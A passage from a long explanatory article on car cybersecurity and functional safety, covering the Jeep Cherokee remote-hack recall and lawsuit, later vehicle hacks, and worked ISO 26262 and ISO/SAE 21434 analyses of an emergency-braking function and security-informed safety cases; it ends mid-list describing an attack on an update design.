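The official forms did not suit this kind of problem. FCA US entered 0 for the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect in 2015, and 1% in an amended report two years later. The 0 fits the company's legal position but not the open port. NHTSA's summary of the case, *ODI Resume* (2015), has a table of failure reports with zeros for complaints, crashes, injuries and deaths. The only entry is under "Other", for the researchers' demonstration.

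Nevertheless, NHTSA called the problem a "software security defect condition" and used the phrase again in a letter to FCA US that September. The recall showed carmakers how the regulator would treat a serious remote vulnerability. Because FCA US had agreed to the recall, no court had to decide whether the problem was legally a defect.

NHTSA also investigated whether the repair worked and whether anyone had been attacked. Its closing summary, reproduced in *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, lists 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking or theft, 26 of them made after the *Wired* article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported stalled engines and one reported sudden acceleration, but none described the steering and braking effects that the researchers had demonstrated. NHTSA did not confirm hacking in any of the records. The timing suggests that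 publicity led many owners to blame hackers for ordinary faults. Specialists at the Saudi plant made the opposite mistake, missing an attack while they looked for a fault.

The investigation led to further repairs. FCA US recalled another 7,810 vehicles, all Jeep Renegades. Outside testers found more vulnerabilities, which the company and Sprint fixed. According to SC Media's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack* (2016), NHTSA closed the case on 5 January 2016 after finding that the units Harman had sold to other companies were not vulnerable.

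### Is an unexploited vulnerability a safety defect?

FCA US had a reasonable case that the Cherokee was not defective. An open port does not make a vehicle do anything dangerous until somebody commits a crime. A car is not defective merely because a saboteur can cut its brake lines, and it is not obvious why a saboteur with a laptop should be different. The law has also tended to associate defects with breakdowns. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court described a defect in terms of a significant number of failures in normal operation. ISO 26262, the carmakers' functional safety standard, likewise counted only hazards caused by malfunctions at the time. Researchers will also keep finding flaws in any connected car, and if each one triggers a recall, owners may stop paying attention to the notices.

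One argument for calling the vulnerability a defect is that FCA US had left the port open by mistake, so the vehicles were not built as even the company intended. Federal law also defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and the definition does not exclude accidents that somebody causes on purpose. The comparison with brake lines fails on scale, because a saboteur has to visit each car, whereas the Jeep's attackers could work from anywhere on Sprint's network. The lack of earlier attacks counts for little, because the researchers were about to present their method at two hacking conferences, and after that many more people would know where to look.

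As with the boiler, publishing the hack can raise the risk without any change to the machine. But if the defect is the open port, it was there from the start, and publication only affects how urgently the company has to fix it.

NHTSA had the better argument about the Jeep, mainly because the attack was remote, affected a very large number of vehicles and reached the brakes. A recall would be hard to justify for a flaw that only let strangers change the radio station. *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a US government notice issued by IC3 in March 2016, makes a similar distinction, stating that the safety risk could rise significantly if an attacker can manipulate critical vehicle controls. NHTSA's enforcement guidance, issued that September, listed malicious cyberattack alongside fire and stalling as a harm whose likelihood the agency would consider. A later UN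 rule went further and made managing such risks a condition of approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it.

### The owners' lawsuit

Four owners sued FCA US and Harman soon after the *Wired* article appeared. To sue in federal court, a person needs "standing", which requires an actual injury. Nobody had hacked the owners' vehicles, so they had to allege another kind of injury. Midpage's *Brian Flynn v. FCA US* (2022) reports that they alleged four, and that only the claim that they had paid too much for vehicles with a hidden flaw survived the early stages. Bloomberg Law's *Fiat Chrysler Beats Drivers’ Appeal in Jeep-Hacking Class Action* (2022) puts the alleged overpayment at thousands of dollars each.

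This worked for a while. The trial judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of about 220,000 drivers in Michigan, Illinois and Missouri, and in January 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's objection. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Declines Connected Vehicle Lawsuit* was critical of this outcome and warned of speculative claims against manufacturers over security flaws. The worry is understandable, since almost any connected product will turn out to have some vulnerability, and buyers could always say they would have paid less if they had known about it.

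The owners eventually lost for lack of evidence. Faegre Drinker's *Theoretical Injury Won’t Hack It* recounts that the trial court dismissed the case for lack of standing, and that the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed in July 2022. By then the owners had to prove their injury, not just allege it. They had commissioned a consumer survey and an economist's estimate of what the flaw was worth, but Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022) notes that they had offered no evidence that the vulnerability had harmed them.

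The ruling is consistent with the recall. NHTSA had to consider what might happen to people on the road, so the absence of victims was no reason to wait. The court, which never decided whether the vehicles had been defective, had to consider what had already happened to four owners and the people they represented, who had received a free repair. A carmaker in the same position could therefore face a recall of its whole fleet and still owe the owners nothing.

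### Later attacks, and whether anyone has been hurt

Some later researchers found it easier to go through the carmaker's computers than through the car. In 2024 Sam Curry and colleagues showed that flaws in Kia's web systems let them locate, unlock and start a car if they knew its number plate. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah published a similar attack through a website for Subaru employees, which also gave them a year of a car's past locations. Neither attack reached the steering or brakes, but starting a car remotely in a closed garage is dangerous because the exhaust contains carbon monoxide. A safety analysis that covered only the vehicle would miss both attacks, since the flaws were on company servers.

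A third attack was more like the one on the Jeep. In April 2025, ten years later, the security company PCAutomotive presented a way to take over a 2020 Nissan Leaf through its entertainment system. The attacker had to be nearby to break in over Bluetooth, but could then control parts of the car over the internet from any distance. This included operating the doors, mirrors and wipers, and turning the steering wheel while the car was moving.

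There is no confirmed injury from the Jeep vulnerability. Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC, No. 20-1698 (7th Cir. 2022)* (2022) records that only one of the vehicles had been successfully hacked, in the *Wired* test. As of the end of 2025, there was also no publicly confirmed case of an attack outside research injuring someone through the controls of any other make of car. Criminals do attack cars electronically, but mostly to steal them, as Checkoway and colleagues had thought more likely.

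## ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 applied to one braking function

A carmaker that develops a braking system today usually analyses it for malfunctions under ISO 26262 and for attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, which did not exist when FCA US recalled the Jeep. Autonomous emergency braking (AEB) is a good example for comparing the two analyses. AEB uses cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect an obstacle ahead, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. If AEB brakes a car fully on a clear motorway, the vehicle behind may run into that car. Either a faulty sensor or a false command from an attacker could cause this braking.

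### How ISO 26262 left attack out

ISO 26262 is the carmakers' version of IEC 61508. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it for cars in 2011 and added trucks, buses and motorcycles in 2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers only hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Fire, smoke, radiation and similar hazards count only if such a malfunction directly causes them. The 2011 scope, which BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* reproduces, is also limited to malfunctioning behaviour.

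This wording doesn't mention attack, but it has much the same effect as the FAA's sentence on sabotage. Unintended full braking counts as a hazard, but engineers who look for failed parts and design errors may miss a forged command as a cause, because the brake controller receives what looks like a valid request and brakes as designed.

According to *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, by Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 did not mention security at all. The paper attributes this mainly to the fact that functional safety standards protect against failures and some foreseeable misuse, but not against intentional abuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the parent standard, already required engineers to consider malevolent action in hazard analysis. ISO 26262 did not adopt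 this requirement. Slow revision then prolonged the gap. The paper puts the usual interval between editions of safety standards at about ten years, and American researchers first showed that they could take over a car remotely in 2011, the same year the edition was published.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 lists "references to cyber security" among its main changes. The most important of these references requires a company to identify where functional safety and cybersecurity interact, and to set up communication channels between the people responsible. A safety engineer therefore has to talk to the security team, but can still leave attackers out of the hazard analysis because the standard's scope is still malfunctioning behaviour.

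### The cybersecurity standard and the UN regulation

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards, published the vehicle cybersecurity guidebook SAE J3061 in January 2016. The same year, ISO and SAE began work on a full standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which appeared in August 2021 and replaced the guidebook. It covers a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning and, according to SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021), prescribes no specific technology.

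ISO/SAE 21434 resembles ISO 26262 more than its predecessor, SAE J3061, does. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, counted fifteen references to ISO 26262 in ISO/SAE 21434 and two to SAE J3061. Counting references is a crude measure, but the two ISO standards also share many requirements, including a plan, an independent assessment, and a structured case for the finished product.

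Neither standard is law, but UN Regulation 155, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted in June 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval. Under type approval, which many countries use, an authority has to approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation requires the manufacturer to have a certified management system for identifying risks, testing defences and monitoring vehicles on the road. In the European Union, it applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles from July 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as increasingly a de facto requirement, because companies use it to prepare for such rules.

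An authority that applies Regulation 155 can refuse to approve a vehicle before it is sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA generally has to act after vehicles are sold, as it did with the Jeep.

### Unintended braking as a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They describe the system, list ways it could malfunction, and combine each malfunction with a driving situation. They then rate each combination on three scales.

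| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1–10% of operating time | Difficult or impossible to control |
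| 4 | – | Over 10% of operating time | – |

The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. ISO 26262 gives a look-up table, but adding the class numbers produces the same answer. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a 0 on any scale, means that ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

For full braking at 130 km/h with another car close behind, people could die, so severity is S3. Cars spend well over a tenth of their operating time on motorways, so exposure is E4. Controllability covers everyone at risk, including the driver behind, who has almost no time to react, so it is C3. The total is

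3 + 4 + 3 = 10,

which gives ASIL D. The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "AEB must not brake fully unless a collision is imminent", and the level applies to that goal.

Another competent analyst might count only the time when another car is close enough to hit the braking one, and estimate that at 5% of operating time. Exposure would then be E3 and the level would be C. The more narrowly an analyst describes a situation, the rarer it looks, which is a reason to check how a company has divided up its driving situations.

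The HARA sets how rare an AEB malfunction has to be and how carefully the company has to work to achieve that. It does not estimate how often AEB will malfunction. For ASIL D, one target ISO 26262 offers for random hardware failures is fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### Unintended braking as an attack

The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 begins with something worth protecting. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, explain the steps using a headlamp, an example taken from a draft of the standard. For AEB they could look like this:

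1. The *asset* is the brake request that the AEB computer sends over the car's internal network. The property that matters is integrity, meaning that nobody has forged or altered the request.
2. The *damage scenario* is that the car brakes fully at 130 km/h and the car behind hits it.
3. The *threat scenario* is that an attacker forges a brake request.
4. The *attack path* is the series of steps the attacker takes to get there.
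5. The *impact rating* covers safety, money, operation and privacy, each from negligible to severe.
6. The *attack feasibility rating* runs from very low to high.
7. The *risk value*, from 1 to 5, combines impact and feasibility.
8. The *treatment decision* is to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible attack path against automatic emergency braking. The attacker gets close to the car and connects by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to the unit that handles its outside communications. A weak password or a software flaw gives the attacker full control of that unit. The attacker then studies its software, forges commands, and sends them through the car's central gateway to the brakes. The route is similar to the one through the Jeep's radio.

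ISO/SAE 21434 offers several ways to rate feasibility. Li and colleagues use the attack-potential method, which scores five kinds of effort. A higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Scale | This attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and use the weakness | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (several experts) | 6 |
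| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive), 11 (critical) | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult) | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (several bespoke) | 0 (a laptop) |
| Total | | 15 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The feasibility of this attack is therefore medium. The safety impact comes from the ISO 26262 severity class, and S3 corresponds to "severe". The example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 combines feasibility and impact to give the risk value.

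| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risk value is 4. Few companies would accept that for a brake, so most would decide to reduce the risk. The engineers write a cybersecurity goal, such as "the brake controller must act only on genuine requests". But Costantino and colleagues point out that ISO/SAE 21434 sets no threshold at which a company has to act. Two manufacturers could both arrive at 4 and treat it differently.

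The rating is also sensitive to guesses about the attacker. If finding the weakness takes three months instead of a week, the total rises to 24, feasibility falls to low, and the risk value is 3. If it takes six months, the total is 31 and the risk value is 2. If somebody then published a working tool, a moderately skilled person could use public information to carry out the attack within a day. The total would be 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4, feasibility would be high, and the risk value would be 5. The method captures the effect of an exploit that Ladkin described, but only if somebody redoes the analysis when the tool appears.

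Costantino and colleagues cite research showing that the three methods for rating attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434 are not interchangeable. Suppose experts spend more than six months developing an attack over the mobile network. Under the attack potential method, it scores at least 19 + 6 = 25, which means very low feasibility. The method based mainly on how close the attacker has to be would rate its feasibility as high, because the attacker can be anywhere. For something like the Jeep hack, the high rating is the better guide, since the attack has to be developed only once.

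### Where the two ratings meet

Injury severity is the main link between the two procedures. The safety team's S3 rating becomes "severe" in the security team's analysis, so the two teams should agree on how bad a motorway collision is.

The TARA leaves out exposure. This is mostly sensible, because an attacker, unlike a fault, can wait for a dangerous situation. But the situation can still affect the rating through the choice of damage scenario. Dantas and colleagues rate the safety impact as only moderate when a driver cannot switch on the headlamps, because they imagine this happening in the morning. An attacker could wait until night, so this probably understates the risk. Exposure also matters when somebody attacks a whole fleet without watching each car. If 100,000 cars receive the same brake command and 5% of them are on a motorway, 5,000 will brake there.

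The HARA does not include attack feasibility, because a sensor can wear out without anyone using expertise or equipment. It does include controllability, which has no separate scale in the TARA, though some researchers have added one.

The two results also differ in kind. ASIL D is a requirement that applies to the braking goal however reliable the finished system is, while the risk value of 4 is an estimate of the current risk and should fall once the company adds defences. Neither is a frequency of accidents, so adding them would be meaningless. Piatek (2025) proposes a Weighted Safety Score that accounts for both hazards and threats, with weights for different parts of the vehicle. The score could help a company decide what to work on first, but it would not show how often a car will brake without reason.

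### A genuine brake request that fails its check

To stop forged requests, the security team may want the brake controller to check where each request came from. The usual technique is a message authentication code, a short number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. An attacker without the key can only guess the code. A message on the car's internal network, classic CAN, carries at most eight bytes of data, but a full-length code often takes 16, so engineers have to shorten the code. A single guess at a three-byte code still has only about a one in 17 million chance of being right.

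But the controller may also reject a genuine request, and AEB then fails to brake when it should. This can happen if a garage has fitted a new controller with the wrong key, or if two units hold different values for the counter that prevents attackers from replaying old messages.

Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, propose a procedure for such conflicts. The development, safety and security teams meet at three points in the concept phase: to agree on responsibilities, then on goals, and finally on requirements and measures. At the second meeting they fill in a grid, with an O where one team's goal helps the other's and an X where the two conflict. For AEB, part of the grid would be:

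| Safety goal | Security goal: act only on genuine requests |
|---|---|
| Do not brake fully without need | O |
| Brake when a collision is imminent | X |

The grid shows that authentication helps prevent unintended braking and can conflict only with the second goal. When measures still conflict, both teams look for alternative designs and compare them.

Suppose the AEB computer repeats its request every 20 milliseconds. A car at 130 km/h covers 0.7 metres in that time, so losing one request hardly matters. A wrong key is much more serious, because every request fails. A reasonable settlement would be:

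- The controller rejects any request that fails its check.
- The car tests the keys and counters each time it starts, and after every repair.
- If checks keep failing for a tenth of a second, about 3.6 metres of travel at that speed, AEB switches off and warns the driver.
- The brake pedal works without these messages.

Switching off favours security, which is reasonable here because obeying forged requests could cause a crash in ordinary traffic, while a lost request does harm only in an emergency in which the driver also fails to brake. It would be the wrong choice for a driverless car, or for a brake pedal that sends its own signal over the same network, because it could leave nobody able to stop the car. The designers would then need a second, independent route to the brakes.

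Both teams then have to record the decision in their own analyses. The safety team needs limits on how often the check may reject a genuine request and how long it may take. The security team has a new threat scenario, in which an attacker makes checks fail to switch AEB off.

### A published joint analysis of emergency braking

Li and colleagues, at Shanghai University and Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, analysed safety and security together on an experimental vehicle. They used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that are dangerous in context, even when no part has failed. A brake command can be dangerous if it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or held for too long or too short a time. For each dangerous command, they drew a tree of possible causes, including both faults and attacks.

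For unnecessary braking, the tree leads to the lidar as well as to the brake controller. An attacker with a light detector and a laser can send the lidar false reflections, making it report an obstacle that isn't there. This attack doesn't require access to the car's network, and authenticating brake requests would not stop it, because the AEB computer itself sends the request. A security team focused on network messages could miss this attack, and a safety team looking for broken sensors would find nothing wrong with the lidar.

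In the joint analysis, Li and colleagues also marked six conflicts between security measures, such as encryption and intrusion detection, and the safety requirement to keep delays short. Each of the four security measures they listed conflicted with at least one of three limits on delay. Two teams working separately could each have approved their own list and missed these conflicts. The analysis also covers a driver who does not brake because the display wrongly shows that AEB is working, though a careful HARA alone could find that case.

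Their combined risk rating is less convincing than their list of causes. It merges controllability, severity and attack feasibility into one level, then translates that level into both an ASIL and a security risk value. Unnecessary braking at high speed comes out as ASIL C and security risk 4. Two features of the method make these figures hard to use:

- It leaves out exposure, which the HARA requires.
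- It makes the ASIL depend on the attacker. If the attacker's knowledge became public, the score for the network attack would fall from 15 to 8, and the result would go beyond the top of the scale. With very strong defences the same braking hazard would get ASIL B.

An ASIL is meant to set how carefully a company guards against malfunctions, and an attacker's skill is irrelevant to that. Li and colleagues limit the problem by using the ordinary HARA for purely accidental causes, and they tell other teams to adapt their matrix.

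The individual scores need checking as well. Li and colleagues describe a worst case but rate its severity 2 out of 3. A rating of 3 would have produced ASIL D and security risk 5. One lidar attack in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* scores 2 for expertise, a value that is not on the standard's scale. A score of 3 would leave the feasibility rating unchanged, but a score of 0 would raise it from medium to high.

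Li and colleagues compared their method with others by listing features, and did not have separate teams analyse the same car to see what each team missed. Hänninen and colleagues came closer to such a test with remotely driven mining vehicles. They analysed the hazards under a machinery safety standard, then widened the analysis to include intentional misuse. They report "quite easily" finding hazards that the original scope had not revealed, though they do not say how many.

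### Contact between teams, but two separate cases

ISO 26262 requires a safety case and ISO/SAE 21434 requires a cybersecurity case (Mohamad, 2021, *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*). Both standards require communication between the disciplines, but neither requires one argument that covers faults and attacks together. *Impact of security on safety* (Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher) criticises vehicle standards for not integrating security with safety.

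The braking example supports this criticism. The safety team would argue that malfunctions will very rarely cause full braking, and the cybersecurity team would argue that the risk from forged requests is low enough to accept. People on the motorway care about a broader claim, that the car will not brake fully without reason, but neither team has to argue this in its case. A question left open in one case, such as how often authentication will reject a genuine request, can therefore go unanswered even if the teams meet every week.

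Costantino and colleagues give another example, an electric window with a sensor that stops it when it meets an object such as a hand. If an attacker only closes the window, the sensor stops it. If an attacker only disables the sensor, nothing happens until somebody closes the window on a hand. As with the boiler's cut-out and temperature setting, an attacker who does both can injure someone on purpose. A security engineer who rates threats one at a time could miss the combination.

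There are reasons to keep safety and security analyses separate, but they don't explain why the standards don't require anyone to connect the conclusions, as joint safety arguments try to do. Eames and Moffett (1999), cited by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, argued that merging safety and security risk analysis is usually inappropriate, and that harmonising the two lets each group keep its own expertise. A cybersecurity case also changes whenever somebody finds a new vulnerability, and a company would not want to reopen its whole safety argument each time.

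Requiring contact between safety and security teams has also not guaranteed much in practice. A 2018 European survey, also reported by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, found that most automotive organisations did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other. The survey predates ISO/SAE 21434, so practice may have improved. Many methods exist for co-engineering, which means running safety and security work together or with planned exchanges, but a 2020 review of 68 of them found that 49 did not address how to resolve conflicts.

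Rules for automated vehicles go further. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to consider cyberattacks that affect the vehicle's safety. The security company PlaxidityX reports in *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety* that the specification requires a TARA to support the safety argument. PlaxidityX sells software that automates TARAs, so it has an interest in reading the requirement broadly.

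### Revisions and assurance levels in 2026

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/SAE 21434 had a new edition by mid-2026. According to ISO's *Road vehicles -- Functional safety* (2018), ISO has marked part 9 of ISO 26262, which covers safety analyses, as due for revision since July 2024. In June 2026, ISO still listed ISO/SAE 21434 in its first edition, and a second edition of the related guidelines for auditors was in the approval phase.

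The committee behind ISO/SAE 21434 has been developing cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs). A CAL sets how thoroughly a company must do its security work, much as an ASIL does for safety. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 describes four levels. According to GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025), a new draft reduces them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced.

In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (2026), Paul Wooderson of the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA explains how the levels are assigned. A level depends on the impact of an attack and on the attack vector, such as whether the attacker needs physical access. It does not depend on the time or skill an attack currently takes, so it should be more stable than the risk value. Each requirement inherits the level of the goal it serves, and a component that serves several goals must meet the highest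 of their levels. Wooderson also compares the independence that ISO 26262 requires of safety assessors with a proposal for security assessors.

| Safety level | Proposed security level | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | CAL 1 | Not required |
| ASIL B | – | Recommended; by somebody other than the author |
| ASIL C | CAL 2 | Required; by somebody outside the team, with a different direct superior |
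| ASIL D | CAL 3 | Required; by somebody independent of the department's management, resources and release authority |

The table groups entries by the independence of their assessors, so sharing a row does not mean that the risks are equal. The braking goal would probably be in the last row for both standards, because its impact is severe and there is a wireless route to the brakes.

The draft also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack should have once the defences are in place. A manufacturer could tell its supplier that forging a brake request must have very low feasibility. On the example matrix, this would lower the risk value from 4 to 2, the lowest possible for a severe impact. The security team would then have a target closer to the safety team's failure target, although still not a frequency. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), Wooderson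 expected the idea to appear only in an informative annex, so companies would not have to use it.

In December 2025 Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (2026), still listed a draft dated July 2026. One difficulty is that the same level has to be meaningful to a chip designer, a software supplier and a carmaker. Mathematical proof of a circuit's design, for example, makes sense for a chip but not for a whole vehicle. Wooderson suggests separate profiles for each stage of the supply chain, and asks whether to link them to the independent security evaluations that chip makers already use.

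## Rewriting a safety case to include an attacker

A carmaker that follows both automotive standards produces two cases, one about faults and one about attacks. Security-informed safety is an alternative in which engineers start from the safety case and identify which of its claims an attacker could make false. They then revise the case until those claims hold under attack, or state where the claims fail. Two groups have published worked examples. Researchers at the consultancy Adelard and City University London revised the safety case for a small electronic device. A group at McMaster University in Canada worked on cars that download their own software updates, and later on a coffee cup.

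### A medical device, claim by claim

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) begins with an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's bloodstream. The case uses a notation called claims, arguments, evidence. A claim is a statement about the device, such as "the alarm sounds if the tube is blocked". The evidence might be test results, and the argument is the reasoning that links those results to the claim. Engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

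The top claim is that the device delivers its service acceptably once it is in use. For a pump, this means that somebody has configured it correctly, the nurses know how to use it, and the pump the hospital bought is sound. Evaluators examine only a sample pump, so the case also needs a claim that the supply chain delivers equivalent ones. A separate branch covers the future, including worn parts and changes in the pump's surroundings.

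Bloomfield and colleagues decide how an attacker would affect each of these claims. They then look for security measures that could support the changed claims, check how those measures affect the design, and repeat the process. The hazards stay the same, but the judgement of how likely each one is to cause harm may change.

| Original claim | Revision |
|---|---|
| The device in use delivers its service acceptably | Describe the expected attackers; add claims that the device protects confidential information and does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
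| It will continue to do so | Cover malicious events as well as accidental ones, and defences that weaken with time |
| Its configuration is correct and its users are trained | Keep the wording; add independent checks, limits on access to configuration tools, and security training |
| The supply chain delivers an equivalent device | Keep the wording; look for deliberate substitution or tampering |
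| The evaluated device has the required safety properties | Add security properties, and show that they do not interfere with safety |
| The developers have dealt with hazards and vulnerabilities | Extend the search from the product to its whole life and to every organisation involved |
| The design is suitable | Change the design to reduce the risks of supply, configuration, storage and use |

Safety engineers seldom have to argue that a device keeps information confidential. Bloomfield and colleagues add this claim partly because details of the pump, or of its developers' tools, could help an attacker. The claim about attacks on other systems is also unusual, because a pump could give every patient the right dose while an intruder used it to reach the rest of the hospital's network.

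The revised case also has to show that its evidence can be trusted. Developers often use a program to search their code for errors, and safety standards already require them to justify their trust in such tools. Once the case includes an attacker, they also have to consider whether someone could make the tool insert malicious code or hide the errors it finds.

To support the claim about configuration, Bloomfield and colleagues take measures from an American government catalogue, such as giving users only the access they need and dividing sensitive tasks between people. The catalogue is a quick way to find candidate measures, but adopting a measure from it doesn't prove that it will stop a particular attacker. They conclude that a significant portion of the case has to deal with security explicitly. Their example is an outline without real evidence, so it shows where extra work is needed but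 not how much.

### Choosing an attacker when there is no attack rate

British safety law usually expects a company to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of each extra precaution against the risk it removes. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that demonstrating this for security will be "problematical". Without a credible attack rate, nobody can calculate how much risk a security precaution removes. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess go further in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), arguing that the usual numerical evaluation of safety no longer makes sense once it has to include attacks.

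*Security-Informed Safety*, a later Adelard paper by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, offers a partial way round this. It applies the method to smart devices, such as radiation monitors and turbine governors, which contain a microprocessor that the user can't reprogram. It grades attackers by ability.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| A | Has no access to the system; may run scripts that others wrote |
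| B | Has physical access but no special training, or unknowingly uses an infected laptop |
| C | Understands basic security engineering; uses standard industry tools and public information |
| D | Is a security expert with customised tools, confidential information and equipment to practise on |
| E | Can also build new equipment, run large trials, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders |

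An assessor can then state, for example, that a device should withstand attackers up to level C, and a reader can see that the claim doesn't cover levels D and E. This resembles the design basis threat for American reactors, and Adelard likewise expects government agencies to advise on the right level. Stating a level is more honest than inventing a probability. However, once a level D expert publishes a working script, someone at level A can run it, so the claim that a device withstands level A attackers needs a date and someone responsible for rechecking it.

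### Supply chains, barriers and ageing defences

The claim about equivalent devices is much harder to support against an attacker than against poor manufacturing. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 pumps and somebody tampers with the five going to one hospital. If inspectors choose 20 pumps at random from the whole batch, they have about a one in ten chance of picking any of the five. In the smart-device paper, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest buying anonymously, so that suppliers don't know where a device is going, and testing the actual units delivered to the plant. A digital signature on the software would also show whether anyone altered it after the manufacturer signed it, but not whether someone inside the company tampered with it earlier.

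In *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) add the independence of safety barriers to the list of claims that need closer scrutiny. As with the boiler's shared password, one intruder may be able to defeat several barriers at once. They also point out that many railway and power plant systems stop when something goes wrong, which is usually safe but makes it relatively easy for an attacker to halt the service. For an infusion pump, stopping may itself harm the patient. The revised case therefore needs arguments about both recovery and safe shutdown.

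Defences can also weaken while the equipment stays the same. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that lets a device detect altered software. Researchers have broken several widely used hash methods, and a smart device may stay in a plant for decades. Adelard's engineers cite the principle that security should not depend on anything that is hard to change. That principle is hard to reconcile with safety practice, where operators often have good reasons to leave an approved device alone.

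Security patches can arrive faster than a safety case can be reassessed. Suppose a supplier issues a fix every month and each safety reassessment takes three months. An operator who waits for the reassessment is about three months behind on known flaws, while one who installs each fix immediately is running software that nobody has assessed for safety. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, raise the same problem as an objection to combined methods that require engineers to re-evaluate the whole system whenever new threat information arrives.

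The smart-device paper suggests staging maintenance and mixing device types so that neither a bad patch nor a single flaw affects every device at once. An operator could also get advance approval for a procedure that handles narrow security fixes quickly and sends any change that touches a safety function for full review. That procedure would need its own safety argument, because an attacker who controls the updates may control the device.

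### The McMaster case for vehicle updates

*Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates* (2018), by Chowdhury, Lesiuta and colleagues from McMaster and a Toyota research company, examines how to argue that a car remains safe and secure when it receives software updates remotely. It presents a template for an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can cover other properties too. The template is written before the product and sets out what evidence developers will need and what standard that evidence has to meet.

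They based the template on ISO 26262 and the SAE J3061 guidebook. It has six main claims:

- The requirements are correct.
- The system meets them.
- The system stays safe through production, maintenance and decommissioning.
- People operate it within the assumed limits.
- The company controls its configurations.
- The company controls changes.

The maintenance claim initially had one branch for safety and another for security, but nothing specific to over-the-air updates. These updates give attackers a chance to tamper with the software on its way to the car, and there is no technician to check the result. Chowdhury and colleagues mention an update to a car's entertainment system that made the head-up display restart repeatedly, with bright purple flashes. No attacker was involved, but a technician might have noticed the fault before the owner drove away.

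To extend the template, the researchers drew the route an update takes from the carmaker's server to the computers in the car. They used Microsoft's threat-modelling tool to look for six kinds of attack along it, including forged identities, altered data and denial of service. They then used the threats and countermeasures it identified as acceptance criteria for the evidence. One criterion required messages that somebody could intercept and change to be encrypted or digitally signed.

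They then checked a sample implementation of Uptane, an open-source design for secure vehicle updates, and found that it failed this criterion. Many of a car's computers lack an accurate clock, so they get the time from a server. Each one produces a random number, and the car's main computer sends these numbers to the server. A computer accepts the new time only if the reply includes its own number. The sample implementation sent the request without a signature, which allowed the following attack:

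1. The attacker intercepts the request and removes all the numbers, so the main computer ignores the reply.
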